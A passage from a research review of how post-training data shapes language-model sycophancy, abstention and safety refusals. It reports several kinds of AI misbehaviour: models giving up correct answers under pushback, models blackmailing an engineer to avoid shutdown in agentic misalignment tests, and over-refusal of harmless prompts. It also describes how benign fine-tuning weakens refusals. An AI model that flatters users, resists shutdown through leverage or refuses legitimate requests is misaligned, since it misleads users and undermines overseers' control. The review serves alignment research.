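Here *s* is the strength of the idea in response *y*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the data implies a reward of 2.0 for complying with a harmful request and 1.5 for refusing, and *s* is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. With λ = 1, the rewards become 1.0 and 1.5, so refusing now has the higher reward.

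Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones. A large λ can teach the model to refuse, whereas deleting examples can at best stop the data from teaching it to comply. In the rewriting experiment, too, changing what the examples taught had more effect than deleting them.

Both methods were less successful with other behaviours. Deleting examples of disturbing fan fiction didn't stop DPO from making the model more willing to write it, probably because the earlier SFT data contained many more of them. Sycophancy on a set of standard tests was already high before DPO, and reward shaping only brought it back to that level. A stronger penalty reduced general accuracy without making the model less sycophantic.

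### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the same Dolci data with a different test. After a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user objects with one of 11 remarks, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer. For Olmo 3 7B, this rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and about 33% after the final reinforcement learning stage.

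Nothing obvious in the data explains the increase. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and in those the user is usually asking for something the assistant left out. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time. A careful reader would conclude that this dataset discourages sycophancy.

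The explanation appears to be which models wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This is an easy way to produce pairs in which the chosen response is usually better, but the larger model also gave in to users 13.6% of the time on this test, compared with only 0.6% for the smaller one.

DPO rewards whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. When model C writes all the chosen responses and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

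$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

which is high for any response that C is more likely to write than R, including responses that never appear in the data. For giving in to the user, Blank and colleagues approximate this by the log-ratio of the two sycophancy rates. With the Qwen teachers it is ln(13.6/0.6) ≈ 3.1. For standing firm it is ln(86.4/99.4) ≈ −0.14. A student that learned this reward in full would therefore favour giving in.

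To test the idea, the researchers kept the prompts the same, had different pairs of teachers write the responses, and trained a new student on each set. Across 15 such students and two further datasets, the log-ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy. These six runs form three pairs, and the two runs in each pair swap the teachers' roles. The student's sycophancy rate before DPO was 12.5%.

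| Teacher of chosen responses | Teacher of rejected responses | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
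| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on the Qwen pairs, without changing any text, moved the student from one extreme of sycophancy to the other. (The paper's main text gives the rates as 35% and 0.6%, and the 38.1% in the table comes from its appendix.) The OLMo-2 rows help rule out the teachers' size as the cause, because there the smaller teacher is the more sycophantic one, and the student still became more sycophantic when that teacher wrote the chosen responses. The contrast between the two teachers also matters more than the chosen teacher's own rate, since OLMo-2-7B gives in far more often than Qwen3-32B but produced a much less sycophantic student.

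Reversing the labels trains the student to write like the weaker model, so it isn't a usable remedy. The student trained on reversed labels scored 39.3% on MMLU, compared with 57.7% for the student trained on the original labels, partly because it often failed to give a clear answer.

The result also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a particular wrong answer, Olmo 3 7B gave in 97% of the time both before and after DPO. On those prompts Qwen3-0.6B was slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B (59.1% against 54.0%), so the log-ratio would have been close to zero. The log-ratio predicts the response to vague objections, but a developer can't assume that it predicts sycophancy in general. This may also partly explain why Bhalla and colleagues saw little change on other tests.

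### Why removing 60,000 examples had little effect

Blank and colleagues tried to remove the sycophancy by filtering the training pairs. They computed how DPO changed the model's internal state, on average, across the sycophancy questions. For each training pair, they then computed the difference between the internal states for the chosen and rejected responses, and removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to the change from DPO. In earlier work by other researchers, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing up to 60,000 didn't reduce sycophancy.

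Training on random samples of the Qwen pairs suggests why.

| Random Qwen pairs in the training set | Student's sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The dataset contains 125,000 of these pairs, so 65,000 would remain even if all 60,000 deletions had come from them. If every pair reflects a little of the contrast between the teachers, those 65,000 are enough to produce a rate of nearly 30%.

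A random sample would contain its share of any especially harmful pairs, so the random samples alone don't prove that the signal is spread out. In a second experiment, the researchers used another scoring method to pick the 25,000 pairs predicted to teach the most sycophancy and trained students on only those. These students were at most 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs. But in an older preference dataset, built without the fixed pair of teachers, the same method found a subset that made the student clearly more sycophantic.

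The training objective also affects the rate. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones raised it to between 32% and 45%. SFT doesn't train on the rejected responses, so the model can't learn the difference between the teachers directly.

### Do people's preferences reward agreement?

An older explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer responses that agree with them. If so, a curator might find the cause in the preference labels. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three collections of human judgements. They had an LLM judge rate how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more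 agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often where agreeing was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was largest for invalid moral claims. A curator could find those comparisons and remove or rebalance them. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of these labels, so we don't know how much sycophancy they would produce. Dolci also shows that a model can become more sycophantic even when the labels favour the less agreeable response.

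In their second experiment, they picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each. Under the guide for social harmony, the judge should reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then used the guides as rewards in reinforcement learning with a small Llama model.

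After 1,000 steps, the models inappropriately agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained with guides that favoured the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral guide. The effect was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. For 20 values picked at random, the direction varied. Reading the scoring guide would have revealed this problem sooner than reading the responses.

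### When to inspect rows and when to change the recipe

Inspecting training examples is most promising when the behaviour appears in them, as unsafe compliance does in Dolci, or when a large, measurable share of the data pushes towards it. A high influence score doesn't guarantee that deleting an example will change the model's behaviour, so a curator should retrain without the suspect examples and compare the result with retraining after deleting the same number at random. If a better response is available, rewriting the example is likely to do more than deleting it.

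Reading the data can also give warning of problems with a whole dataset before anyone trains on it. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates a sample of the data, and a simple statistical model uses the ratings to forecast whether fine-tuning will make a given fault more common. When a case where the fault increased was compared with one where it didn't, the forecast ranked the first higher 80% of the time. Using the forecasts to delete individual rows from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, reduced misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions, but the improvement in longer simulated conversations was within the margin of error.

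For preference data, a developer should first run the behaviour test on the models that write the responses. If the chosen and rejected teachers differ widely, a small training run with the labels reversed will show whether that contrast drives the student's behaviour. If it does, the developer can change the teachers. When Blank and colleagues paired Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B, which shows the behaviour at a rate of 5.3%, the student's rate rose only to 15.8%. Using many teachers and a judge to choose between their responses also helped. The rate was 21.1% on the half of Dolci built this way.

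A developer who needs a strong and a weak teacher could instead add pairs that directly reward standing firm, like those Pandey built from TriviaQA. Pandey needed only 1,000 of them to reduce sycophancy in two small models, but it is an open question whether so few could offset 125,000 pairs that have the opposite effect.

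## Does the trained behaviour carry over to new questions and survive later training?

A model trained to say "I don't know" may have learned to recognise questions it can't answer, or it may just decline more often. Zhang and colleagues presented R-Tuning as teaching a skill that transfers between tasks, but newer tests suggest that much of what transfers is general caution. Trained refusals can also fade when a developer trains the model further, even on ordinary data.

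### Better judgement or more caution?

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names into more than 60,000 plausible fake ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Of six widely used open models, Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain on 7.3% of the questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. But the models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about real things, so Llama's low rate may partly reflect general caution.

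A fair test therefore needs answerable questions that look like the unanswerable ones. Thakur and colleagues built DeclineCraft this way from the *Minecraft* wiki. Its 700 answerable questions come from pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, and its 300 unanswerable ones come from pages that editors created later. One model wrote both kinds by the same procedure, and another checked whether the older pages contained the answer. A simple classifier given only the phrasing could barely distinguish the two kinds (AUROC 0.57).

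In the main test, a search tool gives the model five passages from the older pages, and the model may also use what it already knows. An LLM judge sorts the responses into abstentions, premise denials and attempted answers. Without the search tool, models on average abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions and denied the premise on 32.4%. With it, they abstained on 56.4% and denied the premise on 13.8%. Counting premise denials as abstentions would have made the models seem to recognise the limits of their knowledge about half the time without search, when they admitted them only about one time in six.

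Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate judgement from caution. Suppose that every question gives rise to some amount of doubt in the model, and that the model declines when the doubt passes a threshold. If the doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for answerable and unanswerable questions, the distance between the two curves is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

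*H* is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and *F* is the share of answerable questions that it declines. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. *d′* rises when the model gets better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It stays the same if the model only lowers its threshold for declining, which raises both *H* and *F*.

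In DeclineCraft, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with thinking mode switched off, separated unanswerable from answerable questions about equally well, as measured by *d′*. Qwen abstained on 35.0% of the unanswerable questions and 0.9% of the answerable ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.98. Gemini abstained on 87.7% and 21.3%, which gives 1.96. Comparing the models on unanswerable questions alone would make Gemini look far better.

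### Models trained to abstain

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. The two Trust-Align models learned from preference pairs to answer only from the retrieved passages and otherwise abstain. The third, Abstain-R1, learned to say "I don't know" and name the missing information. In the table, answer accuracy covers all answerable questions and counts an abstention as zero. The *d′* values and the two approximate percentages are calculated from the paper's figures.

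| Model | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: abstained | *d′* | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 2% | 1.6 | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 1.1 | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 4% | 1.9 | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 1.1 | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 1.4 | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 1.8 | 44.9% |

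Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly far more often than the model it came from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell by more than half. Its training rule was stricter than the test's, since DeclineCraft also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge, but this difference explains only a small part of the result. The search tool returned the passage behind the answer for 91.0% of the answerable questions, so under the stricter rule Trust-Align 3B should have declined about 9% of them. It declined 56%.

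Trust-Align 3B scored 52.2% on the questions it answered, close to the original model's 50.3% on those the original attempted. The original scored 43.2% on the questions that Trust-Align declined, which implies about 57% on the rest. Trust-Align therefore tended to decline slightly harder questions, but its answers to the others were slightly worse than the original's.

Abstain-R1 did better. Much of its caution comes from its prompt, which alone raised the untrained model's correct abstentions from 35.7% to 75.7%. With the same prompt, training raised the score on unanswerable questions by 12 points and lowered the score on answerable ones by only 2.8. Thakur and colleagues compare Abstain-R1 with other, mostly larger models and conclude that abstention training moves models along the existing trade-off and not beyond it. But Abstain-R1 seems to have gained some judgement relative to the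 model it was trained from. Some of that gain may only be a change of wording, because a model that replaces premise denials with abstentions also gets a higher *d′*.

### When the retrieved documents don't help

Most abstention data doesn't cover cases where a model can answer a question but the search results it is given are useless. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and varied the documents at test time. One method, R-Tuning, used questions without documents. Another paired every training question with irrelevant documents, and the target was the correct answer if the model could already give it and "I don't know" otherwise.

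| Documents in the test prompt | Measure | Original model | R-Tuning | Trained with irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Known questions declined | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| None | Right overall | 42.7% | 45.7% | 48.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | Known questions declined | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| Ten irrelevant | Right overall | 29.0% | 45.7% | 62.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Known questions declined | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% |
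| One relevant, nine irrelevant | Right overall | 86.3% | 83.0% | 78.7% |

"Right overall" counts correct answers and justified refusals. Irrelevant documents made the original model decline a third of the questions it could answer without them, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. Training with irrelevant documents lowered the share and more than doubled the "right overall" score. But when one document did contain the answer, the model trained this way declined 17.1% of the questions it could answer from memory, and the original model did best. The training examples had taught the model to answer from memory or decline, but not to use a helpful document.

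Better refusals also didn't guarantee better confidence estimates. Zhou and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. They trained one version on prompts containing both relevant and irrelevant documents, always with the correct answer as the target. This version never declined to answer, but with ten irrelevant documents at test time it scored 0.189, compared with 0.216 for the version that had learned to decline.

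A developer can use confidence estimates to decide when to withhold an answer, instead of relying on the model to decline. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with and without documents, and used the comparison to decide whether to trust its memory, use the documents or abstain. For the version trained with irrelevant documents, this method raised the overall score from 62.0% to 72.9% and cut refusals of known questions from 27.0% to 17.6%. These figures come from prompts in which every document was irrelevant, so they don't show how much the method helps when some documents are useful.

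### Do "I don't know" and "I won't" share a mechanism?

If a model uses some of the same internal machinery for abstentions and safety refusals, training one may change the other. Son and colleagues looked for this overlap using their 213 sets of four matched prompts. For each set, they subtracted the model's internal state for an answerable prompt from its state for the unanswerable partner. The average difference is the direction in which the state shifts when the model abstains. They computed a direction for safety refusals in the same way and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

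At the layer where they matched best, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. A probe trained to tell harmful prompts from their harmless partners also separated unanswerable prompts from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. But a probe trained on the unanswerable prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the harmful ones, where guessing would give 50%.

The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the last layers. The shared direction made words such as "sorry" more likely, while the difference between the directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects refusal and then selects the reason for it. That would help explain why many refusals sound alike even when their reasons are unrelated.

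### The order of training

In the same study, Son and colleagues trained models with two existing methods. They took "I don't know" data from CRaFT and safety data, which also aims to reduce over-refusal, from *FalseReject*. They trained on each dataset alone, on both in sequence, and on both mixed together. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | General exam (MMLU) | School mathematics | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | Harmless XSTest prompts declined |
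|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| "I don't know" data only | 65.5% | 42.3% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 59.6% |
| Safety data only | 57.4% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 19.2% | 12.4% |
| "I don't know", then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then "I don't know" | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 8.3% | 74.8% |
| Both mixed | 55.4% | 52.3% | 37.9% | 14.2% | 16.0% |

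Each kind of data also affected the behaviour the other was meant to teach. The "I don't know" examples more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The safety examples lowered the share of trivia questions answered correctly by 14.6 points but barely reduced wrong answers, so the extra abstentions were almost all on questions the model would have got right. This spillover is consistent with a shared mechanism, though the experiment doesn't show that the shared direction caused it.

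Training on safety first and "I don't know" second did the most damage. Son and colleagues suggest that the safety data broadly suppressed answering before the second stage could make refusals more selective, but they didn't test this explanation. Alternatively, the last stage may have the most influence. The better order ends with *FalseReject*'s helpful answers to alarming but harmless prompts, which can repair over-refusal, while the worse order ends with CRaFT. The model trained on CRaFT alone has milder versions of some of the same faults, including weaker mathematics and many refusals of harmless prompts.

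The exam scores don't fit this second explanation as well. CRaFT alone slightly raised Llama's MMLU score, but the score fell by more than 16 points when CRaFT followed the safety data, so the two stages must interact. The damage also varies by model. With the safety data first, Qwen2.5-7B lost about 8 points on MMLU and Gemma-2-9B lost about 11, but each lost only about 2 points in mathematics.

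A developer who needs both behaviours has some reason to put the safety data last, since that order gave the best balance in all three models. It would also be worth testing whether training on a small set of ordinary answers after the less successful order undoes the damage.

### Reasoning training

Developers often follow these stages with reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how this affects abstention, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They compared two existing reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. DeepSeek's distilled model was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1 from Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training covers best.

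In many failures, the model expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Giving the models more room to reason made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining.

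Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked abstention through the stages of Tülu 3's post-training, using its published versions. Post-training as a whole improved abstention over the base model on most kinds of question, but did little for questions that lacked necessary context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention, probably because a model rewarded only for correct answers loses nothing by guessing. Abstain-R1 avoided this by including unanswerable problems in its reinforcement learning.

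All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two reasoning models differ from their originals in everything the extra training changed. DeclineCraft has newer evidence from 13 models whose thinking can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Without the search tool, thinking significantly reduced correct abstentions in eight of the models and increased them in none, with an average fall of 14 points across all 13. It turned 372 abstentions into premise denials ("no such item exists"), which may sound more careful than guesses but have no better grounds. It turned only 51 premise denials into abstentions.

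With the search tool, thinking made almost no difference on average, because correct abstentions rose by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 points in the other seven. The effect of thinking on abstention therefore depends on the model and on the evidence in the prompt.

### Ordinary data can weaken safety refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven chat models on five harmless datasets, three times each. Each run took only 200 steps and 1,600 examples, and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A run counted as weakening refusal if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

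Training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 runs. Dolly, another instruction dataset, weakened them in 18 runs, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. Mathematics problems weakened them in only three runs, all with the same model, and medical exam questions in none. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. It complied with 34% to 59% after the runs that weakened its refusals, and with up to 84% after training that changed all its weights.

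Training the same model on the same data could give quite different results when only the random seed changed. Compliance typically differed by 5 points across the three runs, and in one case by 26, so a developer who checks a single fine-tuned model may get an unrepresentative result.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. They trained probes to separate the two using each original model's internal states, then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes worked as well as they had on the original models, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

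The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins. There, the separation between harmful and harmless requests, also measured by *d′*, shrank to 38% of its original size in a typical run that had weakened refusal, compared with 87% in runs that hadn't. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those the model complied with had moved furthest.

The models can still recognise a harmful request, but they no longer refuse as reliably when they do. This evidence is correlational, because Cao and colleagues didn't restore the separation to see whether refusals returned. If the explanation is right, a developer mainly needs to restore the habit of refusing rather than teach the model again what harm is. An obvious remedy to test is mixing a few hundred safety examples into the new data, since Bianchi and colleagues found that this many reduced harmful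 answers in models trained on Alpaca.

### Teaching the reasons

A related problem is getting an AI agent to decline a harmful action that nobody asked it to take. In *agentic misalignment* tests, a fictional scenario gives the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*).

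| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

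The first dataset had only a small effect, though it should have been the easiest to learn from because every example showed the right choice in a situation much like the test. To make the second, the researchers added instructions about ethics and openness to the system prompt while a model wrote the responses, then removed those instructions before training. These responses gave more reasons for the same choices, and they worked much better.

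The advice dataset is quite different from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice but never acts on its own. A model wrote these examples in several steps from sections of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. In the last step, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to match. Without this rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Being different from the tests therefore doesn't help by itself, and the quality of the response seems to have made most of the difference.

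The advice data also did best on a broader automated assessment, while training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Training on cases like the test can make the test less informative without fixing the underlying problem.

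Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Neither kind targeted the tests, yet training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Two models first read documents about different sets of principles, then received identical alignment fine-tuning. They ended up with different values, so the documents evidently influenced what the models learned from the later examples.

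It is less clear whether such effects last. In Anthropic's experiment, the benefit of the documents survived reinforcement learning, but the researchers had chosen tasks that reward harmless behaviour. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from OpenAI, reports a harder test, in which the effects of training on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after reasoning training. In realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned ones. The two companies used different documents and models, so the results don't contradict each other, but the Anthropic result alone is weak evidence that the benefit would survive training for other goals.

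The advice data shows that trained behaviour can generalize broadly, at least across the situations Kutasov and colleagues measured. But developers can't assume it will, and have to check with tests that don't resemble the training data.

None of these studies applied the same approach to factual doubt. A comparable dataset might show the assistant helping a user decide whether the available evidence supports a claim, and explaining what is missing. If training on this data made the model better at recognising the limits of its own knowledge, *d′* should rise on questions from subjects absent from the training data. If the model only became more hesitant, it would abstain more often on both answerable and unanswerable questions.
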